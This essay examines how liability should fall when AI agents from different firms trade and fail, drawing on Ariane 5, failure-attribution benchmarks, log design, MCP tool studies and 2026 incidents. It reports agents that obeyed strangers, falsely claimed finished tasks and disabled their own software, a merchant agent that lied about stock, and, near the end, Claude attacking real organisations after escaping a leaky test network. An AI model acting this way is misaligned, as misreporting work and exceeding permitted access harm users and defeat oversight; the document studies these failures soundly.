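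Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or well within their limits. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision, but the justification was missing from the source code, and the volume of project documents left the assumption "obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers. The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so its readers had nothing to compare the limit with.

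The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that the supplier had only followed its specification. The Board wanted to require a declaration of limitations for every mission-critical device, which amounts to publishing the assumptions in an interface contract. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, giving justification documents the same attention as code, and clarifying authority among the partners.

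A declaration alone might not have saved the rocket, because somebody still had to compare the limit with the new trajectory. The best opportunity to catch the mismatch was in the system tests at the industrial architect's site, but those tests used a software stand-in for the unit, much as developer A tested against a simulated wholesaler. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Ariane 5 case therefore supports requiring the supplier to declare its limits and the integrator to compare them with the intended use. The integrator's duty is harder to meet with agents, because developer B can change its pricing at any time, whereas the rocket's trajectory was available before launch.

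### Behaviour that nobody promised

Engineers never list many of the assumptions their systems rely on. Hyrum's law, an observation by Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its developers promise in the documentation. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* adds that a prominent warning in the documentation doesn't stop users from relying on these behaviors.

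*Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) gives examples from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. When a sorting routine finds two equal items, it may leave them in either order. A compiler that relies on the order it happens to get will work until someone updates the routine, and may then produce different output from the same source code.

The 24-hour quote period is the same kind of dependence. In variant 1, developer B never promised that quotes would last 24 hours, but they always had. An agent that remembers past purchases could learn this pattern while in use, without any engineer at developer A designing it in. In that case, developer A could not have listed the assumption before release.

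Hyrum's law therefore counts against expecting a complete list from any developer. It also counts against making developer B keep everything steady that a buyer might have noticed, such as response times, rounding and the order of offers, because B could then hardly update its agent. B could instead offer buyers a test version of the sales agent that deliberately varies whatever B has not promised, for example by letting some quotes lapse after an hour and others after a week. If the purchasing agent lost money in this test, developer A would have found an assumption it had never noticed. The test can reveal only reliance on behaviours that B thinks of varying, but A would no longer have to depend on introspection to find assumptions it has overlooked.

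### One record, two orders

Two agents can interpret a term differently even when it is written down. In Reid and colleagues' example of a coffee order, the buyer's agent read "18, 03-07-2026" as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent read it as 18 crates on 3 July.

Ordinary use would probably reveal the confusion over dates. In a year of 365 days, 221 fall after the 12th of the month, and an agent that swaps day and month would reject them because there are only 12 months. Twelve dates, such as 5 May, are the same either way. The agent would accept the other 132 but read them as the wrong day. Two firms could miss the problem if they tested only with orders for early in the month, but a delivery on the 20th would cause an error.

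The confusion over units gives no such warning, and a format check can't catch it, because 18 is a valid quantity of either bags or crates. If a buyer wants 18 bags and the supplier reads the order as 18 crates of 20, the supplier sends 360 bags. The firms could prevent this by adding a field for the unit, but somebody would first have to realise that the unit is in doubt.

A read-back can catch the error even if nobody foresaw it. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded a buyer's agent that, before filing a cloud-computing agreement, wrote out the start and end dates, the monthly commitment of $7,900 and the 12% discount, and asked the seller's agent to object if anything differed. It then redid the arithmetic instead of copying the seller's figures. If the coffee buyer's agent had read back "18, 03-07-2026", the supplier's agent would have confirmed it, whereas "Eighteen bags on Saturday 7 March"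 would have exposed both mistakes. A protocol or a marketplace could require a read-back in full words for every order above a certain value.

### What studies of failed runs find

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in seven systems of cooperating agents. Six experts studied records of 150 runs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and the researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Three annotators then labelled the same runs independently and refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A language model that matched the experts' labels 94% of the time labelled all 1,642 runs.

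The most common failure was repeating a step, at 15.7% of the total. Going ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification made up 6.8%, and withholding important information less than 1%. In one run, an agent that managed a phone service knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervising agent, which didn't ask and repeatedly failed to log in.

These low shares probably understate the problem of unstated assumptions for firms that trade with each other. The agents in each run belonged to one system with one design, so they had fewer conflicting assumptions. Cemri and colleagues also warn that the same visible behaviour can have different causes. An agent may lack a fact because another agent withheld it, because it ignored the message, or because it lost track of the conversation. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

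Writing a requirement down did not ensure that the agents met it. The researchers asked ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software, for a word-guessing game without a fixed list of words, and it still produced one with a fixed list. Describing the agents' roles more clearly raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%, while adding a step that checked the program against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. These results cover only one system and one set of tasks, but they suggest that checking whether agents meet the terms helps more than publishing the terms.

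The 2026 experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues are closer to the retailer's case because each agent worked for a different client. Several of the 20 kinds of failure in their classification concern lost or missing terms. Agents that passed on part of a task sometimes dropped a price ceiling or an approval requirement, or changed the task's scope. Lead agents often declared documents missing without asking for them. In one antitrust case, the lead agent listed an expert report and a sales file as "not provided" without contacting the two agents that held them. Whether a lead agent asked depended mostly on whether its instructions named what the others held. By the same logic, a purchasing agent may be far more likely to ask how long a quote lasts if its instructions mention this or the protocol has a blank field for it.

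Some agents noticed a false statement and still acted on it. A shopping agent wanted eight tents, and the merchant's agent replied that only two were available and the rest would take 18 days to restock. The shopping agent pointed out that the merchant's public shipping board contradicted this and asked for the stock figures. The merchant's agent refused, and the shopping agent gave up the purchase, even though the warehouse had 40 tents. A monitor that reports a breach to an agent may therefore change nothing unless a separate rule determines what happens next.

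Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged most of the runs automatically. They also paired each model with particular software, so they cannot fully separate the model's effects from the software's.

### Which error counts as decisive

After the Ariane accident, a single board had every partner's documents and could read the memories of both recovered inertial units. Firms disputing a $3,000 loss will not have such an inquiry, so researchers are trying to automate the investigation.

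The standard test comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, published in 2025 by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with one responsible agent and one responsible step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) sets out the rule behind such labels. Take a failed run, correct what agent i did at step t, and let the rest unfold from there. If the run now succeeds, (i, t) is a decisive error. As several steps may pass this test, the label goes to the earliest:

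(i*, t*) = the decisive error with the smallest t

Suppose the sales agent quotes $18 at 9 a.m. and raises its price to $23 at 10 a.m. At 11 a.m., the purchasing agent resells the units at $20 without rechecking the price, and it orders them at 2 p.m. The retailer would have avoided the loss if the sales agent had not raised its price or the purchasing agent had rechecked it before reselling. The rule selects the price rise because it came first.

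That is the right answer in variant 3, where developer B had promised 24 hours. In variants 1 and 2, B had promised nothing and its agent did what B built it to do. An investigator who "corrects" the price rise has already decided that it was an error. A log can show that the price changed, but the change is a fault only if it broke a promise or some other standard. Published interface contracts therefore provide evidence for tracing and also help define which agent erred, a question that may have no definite answer without them.

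Other definitions lead to different conclusions about fault from the same log. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch an agent's mistake and missed it, they blame that component. If integrator C had added a price recheck and it failed, the blame would fall on C's recheck, which fits the integrator view. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents in one run, each with its own faulty steps, which is closer to what firms need when they divide a bill.

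### How often automated tracing succeeds

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked current models to find the step responsible for each failure in logs from Who&When. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
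|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the gap between the two Opus models in the last column is a single log. The results show more clearly that even the best model misses the responsible step in about three of every five long logs.

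A model's internal activity may contain more information about where an error occurred than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity. For the small open model Qwen 7B, the best of three prompting methods found the right step in 14% of short logs, while a probe found it in 48%. Some of that gain may come from the probe learning where in a log the labelled errors tend to occur. A probe also gives no reasons for its result, so a firm that lost a dispute because of one would have no reasoning to rebut.

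Failures are hard to trace partly because logs can be incomplete. The Who&When dataset records only what each agent produced, not the instructions and messages it received, and Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of its cases from such logs. They built a fuller dataset of 220 failed runs from three systems and tested the effect of missing information.

| What the investigator has | Right agent | Right step |
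|---|---|---|
| Complete logs and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |
| Complete logs | 66% | 30% |
| Complete logs without each agent's inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only, without inputs or system details | 54% | 17% |

The bottom row is the closest available comparison to a dispute between firms, but a real dispute would be harder to investigate. The retailer would see the sales agent's messages but not what that agent received from the stock database. Rerunning the system would also be difficult, because developer B may have replaced the version that made the quote. The investigators in the table also knew the correct answer to the failed task. Without it, their accuracy on complete logs fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step.

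Chen and colleagues used older models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so newer ones would probably score higher. But human experts also disagreed about the right answer, and better models cannot remove that disagreement. Before the experts discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, again on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Specialised methods are improving. Zhu's *StepFinder* (2026), which doesn't generate text, finds the responsible step in Who&When more often than methods based on language models do, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. But *DCFA* (2026) finds that existing methods often do worse on long logs, and agents that trade for months will produce logs much longer than 29 steps.

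An 82% chance of naming the right agent would help a developer decide where to start looking, but a marketplace that settled 1,000 disputes that way would charge the wrong firm in about 180. These results support the view that the retailer should not have to identify the firm at fault before anyone pays. They are less encouraging for the firm that pays first, which needs the same tracing to recover its money. Fixed rules do much better when someone has written them beforehand, as ContrAgent's results showed for single agents.

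### Why two firms' logs do not join

An agent's account of what it did can be false. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing six agents that had email, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners and passed unsafe practices to one another. Several times, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed it had not. One agent, asked to keep a secret, disabled its email program without properly confirming that the secret was gone.

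Suppose a stranger gives one of these agents an order and the agent then harms somebody. The stranger, the owner who gave the agent broad permissions, and the provider that trained its model to be helpful all contributed. The agents could also rewrite their own instruction files, so an investigator would need the version in force when the agent acted. *Agents of Chaos* leaves open who should answer for such harm. Responsibility was hard to assign even though the researchers had every log in one laboratory. They were looking for single examples of what can go wrong, so their cases don't show how often such failures happen.

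Firms also keep separate logs. An August 2026 opinion article in Observer imagines a patient who receives the wrong medicine after one firm's agent helps with the diagnosis, a second firm's agent writes the prescription and a third firm's agent dispenses it. Each firm can at best show what its own system did, and no log covers what one system handed to the next.

Shekkizhar and colleagues observed a small version of this in a simulated escrow dispute over $428. The buyer's agent reported that the parcel had gone to the wrong address. The seller's agent gave a different tracking number and claimed that the destination postcode matched the order. The platform's agent noticed the conflicting numbers but accepted the claim about the postcode, so it held the money instead of refunding it. The seller's own record contained a different postcode, so a program that compared it with the order would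 have settled the dispute.

Even honest and complete logs can be hard to match. Suppose the wholesaler issues 200 quotes a minute, using its own numbering, and the retailer's clock may be up to five seconds ahead or behind. A quote that the retailer logged at 9:00:00 could be any of about 33 in the wholesaler's log (200 × 10/60). Price and quantity will rule some out unless many buyers want the same product. Four additions would each help with a different question.

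| Addition | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A transaction number that both firms use | Which entries describe the same event | Whether either entry is true |
| A verified identity for each agent | Which firm stands behind the agent | Whether the agent had permission to act |
| A signature on each message | What the sender sent | Whether its contents were true |
| A tamper-evident log | Whether somebody later changed an entry | Events that nobody logged |

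A tamper-evident log works by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short string that a program computes from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

If the wholesaler altered entry 40, fingerprint 40 and every later one would change. The wholesaler could still recompute the whole chain, so it must regularly deposit its latest fingerprint with someone else. If it does this every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour's entries. It can keep its entries private until a dispute arises, as long as each contains something a rival cannot guess.

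These methods preserve mistakes as well as facts, so a signature on an incorrect record would prove only who made the error. In a simulated security incident, Shekkizhar and colleagues saw an analyst's agent correctly name the compromised machine in its written account but enter the wrong one in the field for the machine the team had isolated.

Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Shekkizhar and colleagues want protocols to link every action to the permission behind it, through each agent that passed the task on. A marketplace could impose both requirements on its members, which is the best factual argument for the platform view. But joined logs would help the retailer far more in variant 3 than in variant 1. In variant 3, a signed quote, a signed order and a receipt prove that B broke its promise. In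 variant 1, even perfect logs would not settle the firms' dispute over who should have asked how long a quote lasts.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Monitors that watch every exchange face a further difficulty, because breaches are rare. Suppose a marketplace handles 1,000,000 handoffs between agents, 100 of which involve a breach. Its monitor catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other handoffs.

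True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real. If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 1,680 hours. If the marketplace automatically took a deposit at every alarm, it would punish about 105 innocent firms for each guilty one. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 innocent handoffs.

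A second monitor of the same quality, applied only to the flagged handoffs, would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. This estimate holds only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, and two language models may well both wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless message. A fixed rule about timestamps and prices is a better first filter because it fails only when the data it uses are wrong.

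The marketplace could also wait for complaints before checking handoffs. Suppose 2,000 handoffs draw complaints, including 90 of the 100 breaches. The same monitor would then raise about 86 true alarms and 19 false ones, so roughly four in five alarms would be real. Tracing is much more reliable after a loss than as constant monitoring, which suits the views that start from an injured party's claim. But it doesn't prevent losses such as the retailer's $3,000.

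### An experiment that could decide between the views

No study yet measures how well developers can state their assumptions in advance, or how well investigators can trace a breach between two firms. One experiment could measure both. Researchers would borrow purchasing and sales agents from several developers and keep each in a sealed environment, as Shekkizhar and colleagues did. Before any trading, each developer would list what its agent assumes. A separate group, in the role of integrator C, would read both developers' lists and add any assumptions they think are missing. Half the pairs of agents would trade under written interface contracts and half without them.

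The researchers would then secretly change some of the agents, for example by shortening quotes, switching a date format or letting stock run out, so they would know the true cause of the resulting failures. They should also keep failures that arise on their own, since planted faults may be easier to find. Investigators would receive one firm's log, both firms' separate logs, or joined and signed logs, and have to name the responsible firm. The researchers would need roughly 370 failures for each type of log to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 65% accuracy at the 5% significance level. That is far more than the 28 long logs behind the best current figures.

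If the developers' own lists covered most of the assumptions that later failed, it would be reasonable to hold each developer to what it published. If the people in C's role found many assumptions that the developers had missed, the integrator should bear more of the responsibility. If joined logs made breaches much easier to trace, that would favour marketplaces that can require them. If investigators with joined logs and written contracts still named the wrong firm a third of the time, the retailer should be able to claim from any firm whose agent contributed to the loss. In that case, the firms should agree on how to divide the loss before they start trading.

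## What would move developers to state and monitor assumptions

Even a developer that could list everything its agent assumes may choose not to. Developer A would have to pay engineers to discover that its purchasing agent relies on quotes staying valid for 24 hours, but if the retailer bears the loss when a quote lapses, the retailer gets the benefit of that work.

The economics of accidents usually puts liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, so that they weigh the cost of prevention against the loss they would otherwise pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this principle from the economist Steven Shavell and adds that when several parties could each reduce the harm, those who bear no liability will invest too little in prevention. At present, when an agent's memory misleads it, the person who approves the agent's last step is exposed to liability,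 but the memory's designer is not.

### Finding the cheapest preventer

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, would allocate liability according to each firm's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. A firm's ability to prevent harm depends on what it knows, such as safety test results, and on whether it can change the agent's design or operation. Kolt prefers this test because, if liability depended on culpability, firms could excuse themselves by pointing to the agent's autonomy.

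His two criteria can favour different firms. Integrator C might be able to prevent a mismatch with an afternoon's work but be unable to pay for a large loss. The company behind the language model could easily pay, but it does not know about the wholesaler's quotes. Making that company liable would compensate the retailer but would not make the mismatch less likely.

Kolt also sees a risk in holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones. Large developers might avoid building specialised agents, leaving the work to smaller firms with less reliable products. Developer A might market its purchasing agent as a general office assistant to avoid the higher standard.

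*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes harm from agents as often "bilateral or even multilateral", because it depends on how careful developers, deployers and sometimes victims are. Herbosch therefore wants the law to give each of them a reason to be careful. A deployer's responsibility would grow with what the developer had told it about the agent's limits. This would reward A for documenting the 24 hours, since a retailer that ignored a clear warning would bear more of the loss.

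When two developers' agents interact, the cheapest way to prevent a loss may require action from one developer or both. Suppose rechecking prices would cost developer A 10 a year, holding quotes would cost developer B 50 a year, and either precaution would prevent the same loss. Only A should act, since B's spending would add no protection. But if A's agent misreads dates and B's agent drops the unit from an order, each developer can fix its own fault most cheaply. Making only one of them liable would leave the other's fault in place.

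Faults at interfaces are common in software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) places about 88% of the faults it studied in three categories, which cover how servers are configured and how they connect to tools and host applications. In many cases, the server did not behave as the host expected.

### Two developers decide whether to test

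Suppose the two agents together cause expected losses of 80 a year. Each developer can spend 30 on testing its agent against the other's, and each one's testing cuts the losses by 40. If both test, they spend 60 and prevent all 80 in losses. The table gives each developer's total cost for testing and its share of the remaining losses.

| Who tests | Developers split all losses equally | Each bears the losses it could have prevented |
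|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 40, B 40 | A 40, B 40 |
| Only A | A 50, B 20 | A 30, B 40 |
| Only B | A 20, B 50 | A 40, B 30 |
| Both | A 30, B 30 | A 30, B 30 |

If A and B split losses equally, A's testing saves each of them 20. Testing costs A 30, so A pays 10 less by not testing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither tests and each pays 40, although each would pay only 30 if both tested. If each developer instead bears the losses it could have prevented, testing saves each the full 40, so both test.

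Changing the percentages doesn't solve the problem. A developer that bears a share *s* of all losses will test only if

40*s* > 30

so *s* must be more than three quarters. The two shares add up to one, so at most one developer will test.

To charge each developer for the losses it could have prevented, someone must trace each loss to the right developer. If an investigator names the right developer with probability *p* and otherwise charges the other one, testing saves a developer 40*p*. Testing costs 30, so it pays off only if the investigator is right more than 75% of the time. In the tests on recorded failures described earlier, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of long logs and 67% of short ones. At those rates, testing would save 32.8 and 26.8 respectively, so it would pay off only for the long logs. The comparison is rough because those logs came from single systems, but it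 suggests that current tracing is barely accurate enough to support this rule.

A rule based on fault can avoid the tracing. Suppose a developer bears all the remaining losses if it alone skipped the test, and the two share them equally if both skipped it. This produces the figures in the right-hand column, and a court only needs to know who tested. The card networks' chip rule worked in a similar way. Herbosch notes that comparative negligence, which divides a loss according to each side's carelessness, can lead both sides to take the right amount of care. However, somebody must define an adequate test, or a developer could run a single test purchase and claim to have complied.

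The developers could also agree to test. Each would save 10, so an agreement is worthwhile if negotiating and enforcing it costs each less than that. Two firms that trade every day could manage this, but strangers whose agents trade a single $20 item could not. According to the Coase theorem, well-informed parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is initially liable. Herbosch doubts that this works for AI agents, partly because experiments have not supported the theorem well and partly because the parties cannot price risks they cannot predict.

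Agreement is easier when a test works only if both developers take part, for example because A needs access to B's real agent. If testing alone prevents none of the loss and testing together prevents all 80, A would spend 30 to avoid its share of 40 even with an equal split, provided it expected B to take part. Each developer then needs only confidence that the other will take part, without a penalty. A marketplace could provide that confidence by scheduling joint tests.

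### Whether zero investment is rational

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that in open marketplaces for agents, without mandatory requirements, investing nothing in testing how components behave together is "the individually rational outcome". Such testing benefits everyone, but the firm that does it bears the cost. They cite a 2018 research agenda and two consultancy surveys in support, but offer no model or data of their own.

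They are right in the table's equal-split example, but the result depends on the numbers. If testing cost 15 instead of 30, each developer would test to save 20. Developers can also do only some of the testing. Suppose the first 5 of spending prevents losses of 14 and the remaining 25 prevents another 26. Under an equal split, a developer would pay for the first part, which saves it 7, and skip the second, which saves it only 13. It would do some testing but stop too early, because the second part also prevents more in total losses than it costs.

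Hu and colleagues argue that lack of trust is what holds agents back, in reply to critics who think detailed records would slow adoption. If so, a developer that can show it has tested its agent should win customers. If a customer is worth 1,000 a year and failures would raise the chance of losing that customer by four percentage points, preventing them would save an expected 40 a year, which would justify spending 30 on tests. This incentive works only if customers can tell a tested agent from an untested one.

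A developer's contract terms can remove the other incentive if they leave it with none of the loss, as when they make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In the model, *s* is then zero, and the developer would test only for fear of losing customers or damaging its reputation.

A large retailer could negotiate better terms, but a small one usually has to accept what it is offered. Tort law may not help the small retailer either, since product liability excludes purely financial loss and, as Herbosch notes, negligence law sometimes limits claims for such loss. Without a contractual promise or a new statute, the retailer's $5,000 loss may give neither developer a legal reason to change anything.

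### What tool developers declare voluntarily

MCP tools offer a way to measure what developers do voluntarily. In August 2026, for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 servers from the official registry, all of which run locally as packages from npm, a software library. The 195 that started and answered correctly offered 2,766 tools. None of these tools had a fatal error in its schema, the required description of the inputs a tool accepts, but 58.8% had none of MCP's optional annotations.

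Developers therefore supplied what the protocol requires and often left out what it makes optional. This favours requirements, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than it first appears, because a toolkit can generate a schema automatically, whereas a developer has to think about whether a tool is destructive. Any faulty schemas on servers that failed to start would also have gone undetected.

The result is also evidence against the idea that developers invest nothing. Of the 194 servers that had any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. On a hand-picked list of reference servers and popular community servers, the share of tools without annotations was lower, at 41.5%. Afsar attributes the difference to the reference servers, which usually have annotations. Developers whose work serves as an example to others may have more reason to add these optional annotations.

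An annotation or description can still be false. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code across 2,214 servers in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They asked a language model whether each description and its code were consistent, asked it separately whether they were inconsistent, and had it settle any disagreement between its answers. This check flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with both a description and code, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

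The most common fault, found in about 35% of the flagged tools, was a description that included a function the code did not provide. According to its description, one tool for placing orders on a financial exchange asked for the user's explicit approval, but its code submitted the order immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. An agent developer who read either description carefully would have relied on a false guarantee.

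The true share of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat lower than 11.2%. In a test on 400 real tools, the checker wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 consistent ones, about 4%. If it wrongly flagged consistent tools at the same rate across all 17,030 tools it checked, roughly 600 of its 1,907 flags would be false, and the true share would be about 8%. That is still too many for a buyer to rely on descriptions without checking them.

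Shi and colleagues want registries and marketplaces to check descriptions before publication, reject clear mismatches and display the results to users. Such checks could be efficient, because 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the flagged tools. A marketplace could use the automatic checker to choose tools for human review, but it should not reject a tool based only on a flag, because about a third of the flags may be wrong.

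### When each side leaves the check to the other

A tool that deletes data or moves money can ask a person for confirmation, and so can the host (the application in which the user works with the agent). *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 90% of destructive tools in the registry's servers have no confirmation step of their own. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer toolkits, 32 have no approval step by default.

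Some developers had written down what they expected of the software on the other side. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". This stated assumption about its environment is false for most of the hosts in the study. The toolkits leave approval to whoever builds an application with them. Twelve of the 16 offer a way to add an approval step, but none turns it on by default.

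Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 complete applications among the hosts, then calculated what different defaults would achieve.

| Default | Destructive pairs that run without approval | Destructive pairs refused by the tool | Non-destructive pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current settings | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays the tool's questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
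| Every application asks unless a tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Here the application's developer can most easily prevent unapproved calls, since one new default covers every tool the application connects to. The tools' developers could eliminate these calls by making their tools refuse to run, but most of the tools would then be useless in current applications. Some would refuse even after the user had approved the call in the application, because a tool cannot detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that applications declare whether they obtain human approval, which would let tools refuse only where they need to. The QGIS developers' server could then check their assumption.

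Asking about most tools also has a drawback, because users who see constant requests may approve them without reading. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools annotated as safe. Across all 41 hosts, that figure rises to at least 10.6% when the estimate includes destructive tools that the automatic search missed. Tool developers therefore still need a reason to annotate truthfully, even if the application asks users for approval. MCP's advice to distrust annotations from unknown servers protects users only if the application has another way to decide when to ask.

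Commercial products do much better at requiring approval. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share of pairs without approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. Since 60.7% of the original 25 applications and 47.5% of all 32 both come to about 15.2, the seven added almost no unapproved calls. Yao and colleagues assessed these products from their documentation, which might make them look better than they are. Still, this is the best evidence here that firms with customers and a reputation to protect will add a safeguard without a mandate.

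### Component lists, build records and the Cyber Resilience Act

Software buyers have faced a similar problem with components they cannot inspect. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a program and their versions. When researchers discover a flaw in a component, a buyer can search the list to see whether the program is affected. But different tools can produce different lists for the same program, so a buyer cannot assume a list is complete.

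Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) covers how a program was made. Its records list the source code and build system used. At the higher levels, the build service signs these records, so a buyer can detect whether someone replaced the program after the build.

After developer B's update, an SBOM could show that the sales agent now uses a different language model, and a build record could prove that version 4.3 was running when the quote lapsed. Neither would include how long a quote lasts, because they describe what a program contains and where it came from, not how it behaves. They are useful models for a machine-readable declaration, but developers would have to add the description of behaviour themselves.

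The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns some of this into law. A manufacturer that builds third-party components, including open-source ones, into a digital product must exercise due diligence so that those components don't compromise the product's security. It must also draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) that covers at least the top-level components. Manufacturers assess most products for compliance themselves, and national authorities can demand the documents. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how well manufacturers comply.

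Like Article 25 of the AI Act, it puts the main duty on the firm that supplies the finished product. Due diligence suits the fault-based rule in the testing example, because an authority can ask what a manufacturer checked without first tracing a loss. But the duty concerns security and components inside a product. The wholesaler's sales agent is a trading partner of the retailer's agent rather than a component of it, and a lapsed quote is not a security flaw.

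### What insurance would change

Insurance can strengthen or remove the incentive to test. Suppose developer A faces expected losses of 40 and insures against them. If the premium is the same whether or not A tests, testing would cost A 30 and save it nothing. If the insurer charges 40 less to developers that prove they have tested, A has the same incentive to test as it would without insurance. The insurer would need evidence it can check, such as test records, a list of assumptions and logs of the agent's behavior.

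Insurers could also learn from many firms' losses and tell their customers which assumptions fail most often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that this may not happen without outside pressure. Insurers and their customers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers to limit liability, and may then keep an investigation's findings secret because a report that explains what went wrong can also be used as evidence of negligence. The paper finds some evidence of this in cyber insurance, the closest existing market.

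A written list of assumptions could have the same drawback for developer A. If A recorded that its agent relies on 24-hour quotes and did nothing about it, the retailer's lawyers would cite the record. A firm that never looked for its assumptions would have no such record. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends mandatory disclosure, clearer statutory liability and an easy way to report incidents anonymously. It opposes giving firms blanket immunity in return for a certificate, which would replace the insurer's judgement of risk with a cruder test.

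### Where a mandate is worth its cost

The case for a mandate is strongest when the victim never dealt with the firms and so could not have bargained for a confirmation step. Herbosch would let such victims claim from both the developer and the deployer. He also sees a reason to spread some of the cost through insurance or public subsidies, because agents can benefit people who pay nothing for them and full liability could discourage firms from building them.

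The retailer and the wholesaler can themselves agree on how long quotes last and who tests what, or they can trade through a marketplace that sets those terms. The evidence from commercial applications suggests that some developers will respond to customers, but the missing annotations suggest that many others will wait until a protocol or marketplace requires them to act.

Requiring every developer to test would waste money where little can go wrong. If the expected losses from a small developer's agent are only 8, a test that costs 30 is not worth running, and the developer should pay for the occasional loss instead. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that demanding records of everything would favour firms with more resources. Requiring developers to declare a few facts, such as how long a quote lasts, would cost smaller firms far less.

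## How the views fare on incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real businesses during security tests, and a US appeals court ruled on a shopping agent that had entered a store whose owner objected. None of these cases involved two agents trading with each other, so they test the four views only by analogy. But in each case, a firm relied on an assumption that turned out to be false, and other people suffered the consequences or argued over who should bear them.

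### Test environments that were not closed

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a piece of secret text on a simulated network. Developers switch off some safeguards to see what the model can do without them, so the exercise is safe only if the network is sealed. Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, built test environments of this kind for several AI companies.

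Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises in which its model Claude reached the open internet and then the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude had access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither firm knew. Anthropic found out on 23 July, when it began searching 141,006 recorded runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review, it found a set that the search had missed. The set included a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic reported in its follow-up assessment. The false assumption had therefore stood for about half a year before Anthropic discovered it in July.

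Anthropic had stated its assumption to Claude, which could not make it true. Irregular could have made it true, but neither firm's account mentions a written term between them about internet access. Irregular was also relying on an assumption. In one exercise, it had given the target the name of a company it believed to be fictional, but the name matched a real website. The shared name would have been harmless if the network had been closed, but the network was open, and Claude attacked the real company in four runs.

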